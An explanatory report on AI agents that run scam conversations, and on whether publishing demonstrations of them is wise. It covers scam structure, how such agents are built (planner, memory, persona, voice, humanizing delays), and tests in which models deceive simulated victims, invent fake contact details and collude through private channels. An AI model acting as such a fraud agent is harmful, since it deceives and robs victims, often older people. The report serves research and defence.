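# Automated fraud by AI agents, and whether demonstrations of it should be published

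## What is a fully automated fraud agent?

A fully automated fraud agent is a program, built around a language model, that conducts a scam conversation from the opening message to the final request without a person writing, choosing or approving what it sends. Researchers have built several since 2024 to measure what such programs can do. Criminals also use language models, but accounts from scam compounds mostly describe people working with AI tools, and much less often programs working alone. The term "AI scam" covers both, as well as cloned voices and fake celebrity videos.

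Fraud by message or telephone takes a lot of labour, because somebody has to answer each victim. Much of that labour is forced. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a test of whether commercial language models will run an online marketplace scam, cites an estimate by UN investigators that criminal groups have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked workers to run online scams from compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Criminal groups would not need compounds or guards if a program could hold the same conversations.

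### The basic terms

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces a reply to whatever text it receives. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. On its own, a language model produces one reply and stops. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with memory, goals and tools (a web browser, for instance), so it can take many steps without a person instructing it at each one. A scam agent is an agent that someone has set up to deceive a person into handing over money or information or taking some action.

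A turn is one message or spoken utterance in a conversation. The number of turns matters in fraud because a stranger who asks for money in the first message gets little, but the same request may seem reasonable after several hundred friendly messages. Writing one convincing email is therefore only a small part of what a program must do to carry out a long scam.

For telephone fraud, the agent also needs speech recognition and speech synthesis. Speech recognition turns the victim's speech into text for the language model, and speech synthesis turns the model's reply into speech. Voice cloning is speech synthesis that imitates a particular person. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that an attacker needs a recording of less than 30 seconds to clone a voice.

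Voice phishing, or vishing, is fraud by phone call in which the caller pretends to be someone the victim would trust. It is much older than AI agents, and a person can use a cloned voice to commit it without an agent. In a 2019 case that the survey lists, criminals imitated the voice of a German chief executive and got a British energy subsidiary to rush a payment of $243,000.

### Degrees of automation

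Scammers can use software for a little of their work or nearly all of it. It helps to distinguish four degrees of automation: polishing, drafting, conversing and end-to-end operation.

In polishing, a person decides what to say and AI improves the wording. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of Southeast Asian scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors. From late 2024 the interviews also covered AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT daily. A typical worker wrote a rough message, had ChatGPT rewrite it in the style of, for example, an upper-class professional, and pasted the result into the chat. Workers also used ChatGPT to translate messages into languages they did not speak.

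Drafting goes a step further. Workers in the same compounds pasted in a victim's recent messages, and the model wrote the next reply for them to send. The workers still had to read and forward the text but no longer had to write it, which left them time for more victims. *Four days to make victims fall in love*, an Associated Press investigation by Kinetz (2026), shows how many people one worker can handle with software. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers had brought to a scam centre in Myanmar, said that on a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once across dozens of profiles. He used software that incorporated AI models from American companies. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted some 50,000 people in a month. He told the reporter that "everyone is a robot there," but a person was still operating the software.

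An agent at the conversing degree of automation chats with its target without a person writing its messages. Gressel and colleagues built such an agent and had it exchange WhatsApp messages with 22 volunteers for seven days. Each volunteer also chatted with a human partner and believed that both partners were human. The agent replied to messages, restarted the conversation after long silences, and on the last day asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment of a real scam. The researchers still recruited the volunteers themselves and watched the chats for signs of distress.

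*ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) describes a second system of this kind, ScamAgent, designed to plan a scam call, remember what the other party had said and speak its replies without continuous human input. The experiments, however, ran only in text, against scripted programs that played the victim, and ScamAgent placed no real calls.

An end-to-end agent would also find the victims and collect the money. The nearest laboratory example covers collecting the money. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) gave a voice agent access to a web browser and had it pose as a bank. In a 183-second call, it obtained the login details and security code, took 26 separate actions on the bank's real website and transferred money, which the researchers confirmed. It succeeded in one of five attempts. A researcher played the victim as a credulous customer, so the experiment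 did not test whether the agent could persuade anyone, and the agent had not found its own target. Some insiders told Gressel and colleagues about bots that helped find victims by sending the first greetings, with a human scammer taking over once somebody answered. None of the interviewees reported an operation that had automated all of the trust-building, or the entire scam.

"Fully automated" here means the conversing degree, in which the agent produces every turn, from first contact to final request. A person may still supply the list of targets or receive the proceeds. Badhe uses the phrase in much the same way, for a system that generates the conversation and voices it. A stricter definition, which would also be reasonable, would require end-to-end operation, and none of the systems above would meet it. The looser definition is more useful because scam operations spend most of their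 labour on conversation, and most of the experiments examine that part.

Evidence about one degree of automation is weak evidence about another. *I Do Intend to Deliver* makes this point about an earlier test of romance and impersonation scams, in which the model assisted a would-be human scammer. The score measured uplift, meaning how much the model helped that person, and did not show whether the model could complete the scam by itself. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) ran romance scams in a synthetic online environment and found that moderately sized open-source models could carry one out independently but very small models could not. A model that is good enough to tidy up a scam worker's English may therefore be unable to run a scam by itself.

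### A scam of months and a scam of minutes

Romance-baiting is a scam in which the scammer builds an emotional bond with the victim over weeks and then leads them into a fake investment. Many sources call it "pig butchering", a translation from Chinese that Gressel and colleagues avoid because it dehumanises the victims. They divide the scam into three stages, called Hook, Line and Sinker.

The Hook is first contact. Workers send out large numbers of messages, often disguised as texts to a wrong number, or approach people on dating sites and social media. Among those who answer, they pursue people with savings, few companions and a habit of replying promptly, and drop those who seem poor or suspicious. They invite promising targets to move to an encrypted messaging app, where the platform that hosted the first contact can no longer see the conversation.

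The Line is the trust-building stage, which lasts weeks or months. The scammer writes every day, asks about the victim's meals, sleep and family, and gradually reveals an invented past. The persona is usually attractive and financially comfortable. The scammer brings up investing late and in passing, as something the persona happens to be good at.

The extraction stage, called the Sinker, begins once the victim trusts the scammer. The victim opens an account on a fraudulent trading platform, sees early gains and may even withdraw a little real money. The scammers then press for larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, they demand fees or claim there is an error, and they continue until the victim has nothing left or gives up. The syndicates usually have senior staff take over from the junior worker for this stage.

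That division of labour explains the interest in automation. Gressel and colleagues used insiders' accounts to reconstruct the structure of one Myanmar division, where 87% of the roughly 300 staff worked on the Hook and the Line. Other compounds may differ, but the work there was repetitive, scripted and almost entirely in text, the kind of work language models do well.

Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, describes a common impersonation call in which a caller who sounds like a grandchild reports a car accident, asks for money right away and begs the grandparent not to tell anyone. Other impersonation calls rely on authority. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of software that warns people during suspicious calls, used a scenario drawn from real voice-phishing cases in which the caller poses as a prosecutor and falsely accuses the target of involvement in a crime.

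In romance-baiting, the scammer starts as a stranger and builds trust over time. An impersonator poses as a relative or public office the victim already trusts, and has to complete the fraud before the victim checks. Someone posing as a grandchild, for example, fails if the victim calls the real one. The two scams therefore require different abilities from an agent. A romance-baiting agent can take minutes to reply, but it must stay consistent with what it wrote three weeks ago. An agent impersonating someone by phone has to answer at once in a plausible voice, but only needs to stay consistent for a few minutes. Success at one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do the other.

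### How large the problem is

Official statistics do not yet track fraud by AI agents separately. The closest figure is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles public complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. For 2025 it lists 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints received and 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was roughly $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and bore 39% of the losses.

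Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million. Romance and confidence fraud accounts for only $19 million, but the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so a romance-baiting case that ended on a fake trading platform may well be counted as investment fraud. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, with or without any mention of AI, cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of fraud in the report. The FBI attributes it largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked labour.

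The AI category is loose. It includes any complaint whose information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". That wording would cover complaints about a fake video of a celebrity endorsing a fund, a cloned voice, a profile written by a chatbot or a fully automated agent. It would also cover a bogus investment in an AI company. The FBI gives no separate count for any of these technologies.

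The total could be too high or too low. Some victims will have blamed AI for the work of a human. Others did not mention AI because they never suspected it, and the FBI thinks there are many of them, at least among the victims of investment fraud. The data also can't show a trend, because the bureau did not record the category in 2023 or 2024. The $893 million is best read as the losses in cases where the victim mentioned AI. The data do not show how much of that amount, if any, involved an agent.

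### Why publication is disputed

Researchers who build a scam agent to show that it works must decide how much to publish, because such a demonstration is dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and harm. Banks, phone companies and language model developers need to know what an agent can do before they can defend against it, but a fraudster who reads the same paper learns that the method works and may learn how to build the agent. Fang and colleagues concede that malicious actors could take advantage of their account, but they consider the research important enough to publish, and they kept the agents themselves private. Gressel and colleagues answer the same concern by arguing that crime syndicates already use language models, so openness mainly helps those who have yet to react. They also kept their agent's code private, and the dispute is over how much to withhold.

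## How does an agent run a scam conversation and speak it?

By itself, a language model keeps no record of earlier conversations, has no plan for later ones and cannot place a phone call. The researchers who built scam agents added these abilities with ordinary software around the model. Their designs differ, but between them they use five parts: a controller, a plan, a memory, a persona and a voice.

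### The parts and how they work together

The controller is the program that runs the conversation loop. It receives what the victim said, calls the other components and sends the reply. Badhe put the controller at the centre of ScamAgent, with the language model as one of several components.

The plan divides the scam into intermediate aims, or subgoals, such as gaining trust. A model given only the final objective might open with a request for a bank password, and the victim would hang up. ScamAgent's design links the subgoals in a graph so that the controller can return to an earlier one or try another route when the victim objects.

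The memory stores what the victim has said, what the agent has claimed and how far the plan has got. A language model works only from the text it receives with each request, so the controller has to include the relevant history each time. Without that history, an agent that introduced itself as an insurance clerk could claim to be a bank clerk three turns later.

The persona describes the character the agent plays, including a name, an occupation, a backstory and a manner of speaking. It makes the replies sound like one person and helps the model answer unexpected questions from the victim. Only phone agents need a voice, which consists of speech recognition and speech synthesis.

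Each cycle of a call uses all five. Speech recognition turns the victim's words into text. The controller adds the text to the memory and retrieves the relevant earlier parts of the conversation. It then compares the victim's reaction with the plan and picks the next subgoal. The language model writes a reply that serves this subgoal in the persona's manner. The controller checks that the reply is coherent and fits the plan, and speech synthesis turns it into audio.

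These techniques all have uses outside fraud. Badhe took the loop from ReAct, a general method in which a language model alternates between reasoning about a situation and acting on it. Developers use agents of this kind for research assistance and office work.

### A nine-turn call

Badhe gives the full transcript of one call to a scripted victim. The call is about Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The table paraphrases its first four turns.

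| What the victim says | The agent's subgoal | The tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the phone | Make contact as a Medicare employee | Formal tone and the name of an institution |
| Asks what the call is about | Give a reason for calling | Present the check as routine and refer to federal rules |
| Asks why no letter came | Deal with the doubt | Concede that the post was late and mention a deadline |
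| Asks what the caller needs | Obtain a name and address | Treat the request as a formality |

An employee of a real insurer might say any of these things. The caller is lying about who they are, and no single turn shows that. The fraud shows only in the sequence, as an unknown caller explains away the missing letter, introduces a deadline and then starts to collect personal details. Software that judges one message at a time therefore has very little evidence of fraud to detect.

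In the fifth turn, the agent asked for the last four digits of the victim's Social Security number, which American institutions use to identify people. The simulated victim asked why, then whether it could do this online, and then whether four digits would be enough. The agent had a subgoal for each question. It stressed how little it was asking for, said the online route would be too slow for the deadline, and reassured the victim. In the ninth turn, it got the digits and politely ended the call.

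The agent also gets the victim's name wrong in the transcript, thanking a "Ms. Robinson" just after the victim gave the name John Doe. The correct name was in the sentence the agent was answering, so a gap in the stored history did not cause the error. The scripted victim carried on, but a person might well have become suspicious.

In Badhe's tests, each type of scam had a fixed sequence of four subgoals, which is a simpler plan than the description of the design suggests. In the lottery scam, the agent had to announce the win, make it look legitimate with invented reference numbers, ask for personal information and request a fee. Badhe credits planning and memory with much of the agent's performance but did not test versions without them, so it is unclear how much either contributes.

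### A relationship that lasts a week

A phone call lasts minutes, so the controller can give the model the whole conversation each time. Gressel and colleagues needed an agent that could chat for seven days. Connecting their volunteers directly to a chatbot would not have worked, because a chatbot answers instantly, writes long and flawless paragraphs, never starts a conversation and does not account for the time between messages, such as a night. Their agent handles most of these problems with separate modules.

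The maintenance module manages the agent's memory. At the start of each day, it writes a new briefing for the language model with the persona's backstory, the aims, an agenda for the day, a summary of each earlier day and the 20 latest messages. The agent adds new messages to the briefing as they come in. The latest messages allow the agent to continue the conversation where it stopped, and the summaries keep older facts in a much shorter form. The new briefing also marks the start of a new day, which the model could not otherwise detect.

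Summaries lose detail. If a volunteer mentioned a sister's name on Monday and Monday's summary left it out, the agent would not have it on Thursday. The agent did make memory mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself a second time. It apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted the excuse. Friends forget things, so these slips are less suspicious in a friendly chat than in a call from someone who claims to have the victim's file open.

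The seven-day experiment required only a handful of summaries. A three-month romance-baiting scam would produce about 90, and small contradictions would have far more time to accumulate. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not show whether the agent would stay consistent for that long.

The daily agenda serves the same purpose as ScamAgent's plan, but at a slower pace. The researchers based it on scam playbooks and victims' chats, and it gave the agent a task for each day, such as pretending to be ill on the fourth. Because they wrote it in advance, its pace did not depend on how quickly a volunteer came to trust the agent, whereas a human scammer can speed up when a victim seems ready.

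A re-engagement module lets the agent restart a chat that has gone quiet. After a long silence, the agent uses a language model to judge from the chat whether the other person seems open to more conversation or has already said goodbye. If the person seems open, the agent sends a light message. Writing every three hours regardless would make the agent look like a machine or a nuisance. The agent also keeps to a daily rhythm, so it answers late messages but doesn't start conversations at night.

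Another module makes the text look as if a person typed it. It breaks long replies into several short messages, loosens the punctuation, adds an occasional typing error and delays the reply, sometimes by minutes. It does this after the language model has written the reply, so the content stays mostly the same.

The two personas were a 31-year-old freelance software engineer from Mumbai and a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi, each with hobbies, a family and past relationships. They wrote short, informal messages and revealed their histories gradually. A good backstory can explain odd behaviour. One participant briefly suspected an AI because the answers were so kind, but dropped the idea when the persona said he was typing between work projects.

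### How the agent persuades, and what chooses the tactic

Research on persuasion helps explain why a few polite sentences can be enough. *Vishing* (Triantafyllopoulos, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2025), a survey of voice phishing, applies the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory from the 1980s which holds that people sometimes weigh the arguments they hear and sometimes rely on shortcuts, such as how credible the speaker seems. Fraud mostly works through the shortcuts. People are less likely to examine a story carefully when they are distracted or when it seems to have little to do with them. A live call makes careful thought harder still, because the victim has no time to pause and the caller can adapt to every answer.

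Badhe chose five types of scam to cover five tactics: authority, greed, urgency, empathy and hope. An agent that uses authority exploits people's trust in an institution, as in the Medicare call. To appeal to greed, it offers a large gain, such as a lottery prize that the victim must pay a fee to collect. It creates urgency with a deadline or a threat of arrest, so that the victim acts before checking. An agent that uses empathy shows concern for the victim and listens well. A fake government relief programme appeals to the hope of someone short of money.

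In practice the tactics overlap. Badhe's lottery, job and benefit scams all add time pressure to their main appeal, and none of the five descriptions emphasizes empathy. Empathy is far more prominent in the week-long chats run by Gressel and colleagues, where the agent spent most of its time asking about the other person's life. Sympathy takes days to have an effect, unlike authority, which can work from the first sentence of a call.

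In ScamAgent, the type of scam determines the main tactic before the call begins. During the call, the controller chooses a subgoal and a tactic for each turn, and it can switch tactics when the victim shows doubt. The design also lets the controller make the synthetic voice sound more urgent, sympathetic or official, but the experiments used only text and did not test this.

Gressel and colleagues left much less to the software. They wrote the tactics into the persona and the daily agenda, and the model mainly chose the words.

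*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler agent, ViKing, that makes real phone calls. Before a call, the operator gives it the victim's name and a persona with a purpose, a tone and a backstory. ViKing has no separate planner. Its language model generates each reply from the conversation so far and determines when ViKing has reached its goal or should give up and end the call.

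ViKing still obtained sensitive (though fictitious) information from many volunteers, so a short call may not need an explicit plan. Without one, however, the model has to improvise where it has no facts, and ViKing did so fluently and often. When one volunteer asked whether it knew the name of the company's chief executive, whom it claimed to have met, it invented a name and a history of meetings. The volunteer had the real name at hand and ended the call. In another call, ViKing introduced itself by the victim's name.

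### The speech chain

Like ScamAgent's design, ViKing speaks through a chain of three separate programs: speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis. The builder can use any language model, including one that only handles text. The chain's drawbacks concern delay, interruption and tone.

Delay builds up because each program needs the output of the one before it. Figueiredo and colleagues reduced it by passing the reply along word by word, so speech synthesis could begin before the model had finished its sentence. The average delay was 2.1 seconds or less in three quarters of the calls. Several volunteers said that quicker answers would have made the voice more believable.

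A voice agent interrupts people because it has to guess when they have finished speaking. ViKing treated a short silence as the end of a turn, so it sometimes talked over people who had only paused. One volunteer complained that it started to speak whenever they stopped to look something up. The problem was worst when people spelled something out, because they leave irregular gaps between letters or digits. ViKing would take half a password as the complete answer and have to ask again. This happened in only 45 of 720 calls, but passwords and identity numbers are the information a scam caller is trying to get.

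The volunteers could not interrupt ViKing in return, because it stopped listening while it spoke. Its replies averaged more than 15 seconds in about half of the calls, although the researchers had instructed the model to be concise.

The first step, transcribing the person's speech, removes tone, so the language model receives the same text for a frightened "yes" and a bored one. When Figueiredo and colleagues asked volunteers what had made them suspect an AI, the most common answers were unnatural speech and a lack of emotion.

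### Models that listen and speak directly

Developers have since built models that take in and produce sound with no transcript in between. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of the company's voice systems. The original ChatGPT Voice was a chain like ViKing's. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled speech within a single model, which was faster and kept more of the tone, but it still waited for a silence before answering. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it listens while it speaks. Many times a second it decides whether to talk, keep listening, pause or interrupt, and it can murmur "mhmm" while the other person is talking.

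*How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), by two of the company's engineers, explains the reason for the change. The earlier systems relied on a small program called a turn detector to decide when the user had finished speaking. If the detector guessed too soon, the system cut the user off, and if it guessed too late, the answer felt slow. The language model could not start work until the detector had decided. GPT-Live has no turn detector, because the voice model itself decides when to speak.

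GPT-Live must respond within a fraction of a second, which leaves little time to reason, so it passes harder questions to a second, more capable model and keeps talking until the result arrives. According to Uberti and Malkani, on long calls it also summarizes the earlier conversation in the background, loads the summary into a fresh copy of the model and switches to that copy without interrupting the audio. Gressel and colleagues had to build something similar themselves for their text agent, using daily summaries.

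Full-duplex models are now common. *μ-Bench* (2026) lists five commercial systems and eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI opened GPT-Live to outside developers on 10 September 2026, according to its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. Many of ViKing's weaknesses come from a method that newer systems have replaced, though a scam agent built on a full-duplex model would still need a plan and a persona.

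### How good the voices are in 2026

Current models can answer as quickly as people do, but the fast ones often cut in. *IndicFDB* (Roy, Banga and colleagues, 2026) tested seven voice systems on recorded speech in ten languages spoken in India. In Indian English, GPT-Live answered after 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 0.27 for the people in the original recordings, but it stayed silent through the speaker's short pauses in only 64% of the clips. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live waited through the pauses in every clip but took 1.3 seconds to answer. No system both matched human speed and reliably waited through pauses, although PersonaPlex, an open model, came fairly close in English, answering after 0.36 seconds and waiting in 90% of the clips. The human average is somewhat low because the researchers selected exchanges in which the second person replied within half a second.

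*D2* (2026) shows the same trade-off within one experimental full-duplex model. When the model processed sound in slices of 80 milliseconds, it answered in about half a second but waited through only 21% of pauses. With slices of just over one second, it listened longer before deciding whether the speaker had paused or finished, so it waited through 62% of pauses but took 1.4 seconds to answer.

In a phone scam, waiting for the victim to finish speaking may matter more than replying quickly. A victim who is looking for a bank card or reading out a number will pause often, and an agent that speaks during those pauses has the same problem as ViKing. A delay of a little over a second is unlikely to seem strange from someone who claims to be checking a file.

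The network connection also delays an agent's replies. In *InteractionBench*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) timed seven systems at the caller's end and found that the network delayed GPT-Live's replies by about 1.5 seconds. When they subtracted this delay, its timing score fell from 86% to 56%, which suggests that the slow connection had been hiding some of its tendency to reply too early. Timing measured in a laboratory is therefore only a rough guide to how an agent would sound on an ordinary phone line.

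Systems now handle interruptions much better than ViKing could. In *IndicFDB*, nearly every system responded to nearly every interruption. Resuming afterwards is harder. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) reports that GPT-Live resumed what it had been saying after 90% of interruptions, and that four other voice agents did so after 60% at most. An agent that loses its place in the conversation would also lose its place in the plan, unless a separate controller tracked its progress.

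The chain is still useful for spoken tasks such as logic puzzles, where one scored highest in a comparison by He and colleagues, with 38 of 50 correct, though it came second to last on timing. They also tested whether the systems stayed consistent with earlier parts of conversations of more than 20 turns. Commercial systems passed 67% to 88% of these checks, and open full-duplex models passed 14% to 35%. So an open full-duplex model running alone would probably contradict itself in a long call, however natural it sounded.

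Tone remains the weakest point. *SPEARBench* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven speech models with recordings of people answering the same questions. The models spoke clearly, but most had a flatter pitch than people. They also adapted poorly to the other speaker's level of excitement. The correlation between excitement in the question and in the answer was 0.53 for people and 0.25 for the best model. Most models were better at matching whether the speaker sounded positive or negative. Four models never interrupted, which can also sound unnatural, since people talked over the question in a third of the exchanges.

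These results come from automatic scoring of everyday conversations, and the comparison did not include GPT-Live. Even so, they suggest that a synthetic voice suits some scams better than others. People expect a clerk or a bank employee to speak in a calm, even voice. A caller posing as a grandchild who has just had a car accident needs to sound upset and react to the grandparent's alarm, which would be harder for the models that Thebaud and colleagues tested.

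Doing other work during the call adds a further delay. The voice agent of Fang and colleagues, for instance, had to operate a bank's website while it talked. In *Joi-Bench-Task*, GPT-Live took about 4 seconds to announce a result when the task required one tool and about 34 seconds when it required several. A scam agent would have to keep talking for that half-minute or ask the victim to hold.

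## What do tests on simulated victims show?

A simulated victim is a program or a researcher playing the part of the person being defrauded. Nobody loses money in such a test, and researchers can repeat the same scam hundreds of times. Reported success rates range from zero to more than 90%. Much of that variation comes from how researchers defined success and who or what played the victim.

### A cooperative victim and real websites

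In October 2024, Fang and colleagues tested voice agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agents attempted five scams from the Texas attorney general's list of common frauds. They tried to steal Gmail and Instagram logins, move money out of a bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and collect a gift card while posing as the US tax authority. The researchers ran each scam five times and checked the outcome on the real website, so a stolen login had to work and a transfer had to go through.

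The agents succeeded in 9 of the 25 runs, or 36%. Each scam was run five times. The Gmail theft worked three times, the Instagram theft and the cryptocurrency transfer twice each, and the bank transfer and the tax scam once each. Five runs are too few to rank the scams, because one success in five is statistically compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 72%.

For many of the scams, most failures were transcription errors. In the Gmail runs, for instance, the agent misheard a username or password but carried out every other step correctly. The bank transfer was harder because the agent also made mistakes on the bank's complicated website. Even the successful transfer included five failed actions, two of them attempts to enter the amount, and the agent retried until each one worked. Speech recognition and browser control have both improved since 2024, so 36% probably understates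 what a similar agent could do now. Fang and colleagues expected later agents to do better.

The researchers played a credulous victim, so none of these runs tested persuasion. In the one call they transcribe, the victim's only resistance was asking "What?" before handing over the username and password. The 36% is therefore how often an agent could carry out the scam once the victim had decided to cooperate.

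### Three hundred scripted calls

Badhe tested ScamAgent on a simulated victim, a simple program with fixed rules and three personas. The compliant persona did what the caller asked. The skeptical one questioned claims, asked for proof and stalled. The cautious one voiced doubts, wanted to check with somebody else and said as little as possible.

Badhe tested ScamAgent on three language models in five types of scam, with 20 conversations for each combination, or 300 in all. A conversation counted as a full success if the agent completed all four subgoals and the model neither refused nor broke down. The table gives the percentage of full successes.

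| Scam | LLaMA3-70B | GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical insurance | 71 | 59 | 50 |
| Prize or lottery | 70 | 61 | 52 |
| Impersonation of an authority | 62 | 54 | 43 |
| Job offer | 74 | 64 | 49 |
| Government benefit | 68 | 64 | 49 |
| Average | 69 | 60 | 49 |

LLaMA3-70B's full success rate in this experiment averaged 69%. Badhe's text gives it as 74%, the number most often repeated, but that is the result for the job scam alone, the highest of the 15 combinations.

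The ranking reflects the models' willingness to take part as well as their skill, because Badhe counted a conversation as a failure if the model refused, made things up or lost track of what was being said. Claude 3.7 came last partly because it refused more often. All three models did worst at impersonating police or tax officials, perhaps because that scam relies on threats of arrest, which a model may be quicker to refuse.

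The reported percentages also don't match the number of conversations. With 20 conversations per combination, every result should be a multiple of 5%, but only two of the 15 are. Rounding can't explain results such as 59% or 71%. In every combination, the full successes, partial successes and failures add up to exactly 100%, which would fit 100 conversations per combination, or 1,500 altogether, but Badhe describes 300. A separate set of runs on refusals has a similar problem, because no count out of the 45 runs per model gives the reported 32%. The explanation may be harmless, but without the underlying counts, the averages are best treated as rough. Even if each model did have 100 conversations, chance alone could produce the gap between LLaMA3-70B and GPT-4, though it is unlikely to explain the gap between LLaMA3-70B and Claude 3.7.

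Badhe reports only an average over all three victim personas, which hides how well the agent coped with doubt, an ability real scammers need. For example, if a third of the victims were compliant and all of them gave in, LLaMA3-70B would have succeeded with just over half of the victims who resisted, and Claude 3.7 with fewer than a quarter.

In a second experiment, five people rated 100 anonymised transcripts on a scale of 1 to 5, half from ScamAgent and half from recordings of real scam calls. ScamAgent's transcripts scored nearly as high as the real ones. They averaged 3.4 against 3.6 for plausibility (how credible the caller seemed) and 3.6 against 3.9 for persuasiveness (how likely the call was to convince an ordinary person).

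The raters agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.66 for plausibility and 0.63 for persuasiveness. Badhe calls this consistent, but both values are below 0.667, which researchers who use the measure commonly treat as the lowest acceptable value. The raters also read finished conversations and guessed how someone else would react, which is a different task from answering the phone and being asked for a Social Security number. In half of the conversations, a program played the victim.

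Because both experiments used only text, they also left out misheard words, which caused many of the failures that Fang and colleagues saw.

### Fraud agents that work together

Scam compounds employ teams, and a team of agents might do things that one agent cannot. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated social network modelled on X. A hundred agents played ordinary users, each with an age, a gender and a personality. Ten others were fraud agents that shared the aim of getting as many users as possible to send money. The fraud agents started with a pool of 140 fraudulent posts, covering frauds from fake investments to bogus charities. They could post, comment and send private messages, including secret ones to each other.

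The researchers measured the share of users who lost money and the share of private conversations between a fraud agent and a user that ended in payment. They tested 16 models as fraudsters. A mid-sized open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-32B, played the users except in a few side experiments.

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, defrauded 41 of the 100 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet came next with 17 each, although 64% and 77% of their private conversations ended in payment, compared with 60% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 defrauded more users because its agents were more active in public. They wrote 396 posts and 1,548 comments, while GPT-4o's wrote 204 and 193. The network's recommendation system favoured recent activity, so it kept showing users the busier agents' posts. Volume alone did not help much, however, as Qwen-2.5-72B wrote 534 posts and defrauded two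 users.

Ren and colleagues measured the effect of teamwork by removing only the fraud agents' private channel to each other. The share of users that DeepSeek-R1 agents defrauded fell from 41% to 17%, and their success rate in private conversations fell from 60% to 35%. With the channel open, the agents had posed as ordinary users in the comments under each other's posts. About 15% of their posts had at least one such comment. In 41% of cases, two or more agents had also privately contacted the same user. To that user, several apparent strangers seemed to confirm the same story, an effect that tests with a single agent cannot measure.

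In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of fraud agents at ten, this time running on DeepSeek-V3, and added more users. The share of users defrauded fell from 12% with 100 users to 7.5% with 200 and 1.4% with 500. Ren and colleagues conclude that a smaller proportion of fraudsters does less harm. However, the number of victims rose from 12 to 15 before falling to 7. Much of the fall in the share comes from dividing by a larger population, and ten agents can hold only a limited number of conversations.

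Small differences in this study deserve little weight. It gives the share of users defrauded by DeepSeek-V3 as 11%, 12% and 15% in different places, for what seems to be the same set-up. Several weaker models defrauded 2% to 4% of users even though none of their private conversations ended in payment, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the transfers happen in private. The drop from 41% to 17% is much larger than these discrepancies.

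### Results from newer models

All the models in the tests above are several generations old, so their results don't reliably show how much fraud current models would commit. The old figures could be too high or too low. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models generally defrauded more users, which would make the old figures too low. But OpenAI's o4-mini, which had the highest capability score in their comparison, defrauded only six users, and developers can train newer models to refuse more often.

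Two tests from late 2026 used newer models. For *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure had ten models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, play a seller on an online marketplace. The seller offers free garden furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Each of the four kinds of simulated buyer, from credulous to guarded, took part in 300 conversations.

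The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%, usually by the third turn. If we exclude conversations in which the model declined to play the seller or stopped to warn the buyer, the three easier buyers paid 87% to 92% of the time. One of these was a cautious buyer who said they were worried about paying first. The guarded buyer, who would not send money to a stranger without some evidence that the person could be traced, paid only 21% of the time. Some sellers invented that evidence. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, gave the guarded buyer a made-up phone number in 16 conversations and received the money in all 16.

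Squire's measurements are easier to trust than Badhe's. One person labelled 100 of the conversations without seeing the automatic labels and agreed with them on the outcome in 92. After Squire clarified the rules, a second person labelled 30 of the same conversations and agreed with the first person on all 30.

*Cheap Date?* set a much longer task. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), the agents had to work across a simulated dating site, social network and webmail service. An attempt succeeded if the agent got as far as an email requesting a bank transfer and giving payment details. Nineteen models made ten attempts each, and 21 of the 190 succeeded, all by open-source models. Human reviewers checked the automatic judgments of whether an agent had completed its task.

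The rate was only 11%, even though the researchers had programmed the targets to comply, so resistance from the targets cannot explain the failures. The very small models lacked the ability, while the leading closed models generally stopped before the final email. The 61% and 11% figures do not measure the same thing, partly because a short chat about a delivery fee demands much less of an agent than a romance conducted over three websites.

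### What carries over to real people

A simulated victim is good enough to test whether an agent stays coherent, because the agent only needs replies while it tries to keep its story consistent, recover from interruptions and reach the final request. An agent that loses track of the conversation with a cooperative program would probably do so with a person too. In tests in 2024 and 2025, agents could stay coherent through a three-minute call that included work on a website and through private chats of up to 40 rounds, though they often failed.

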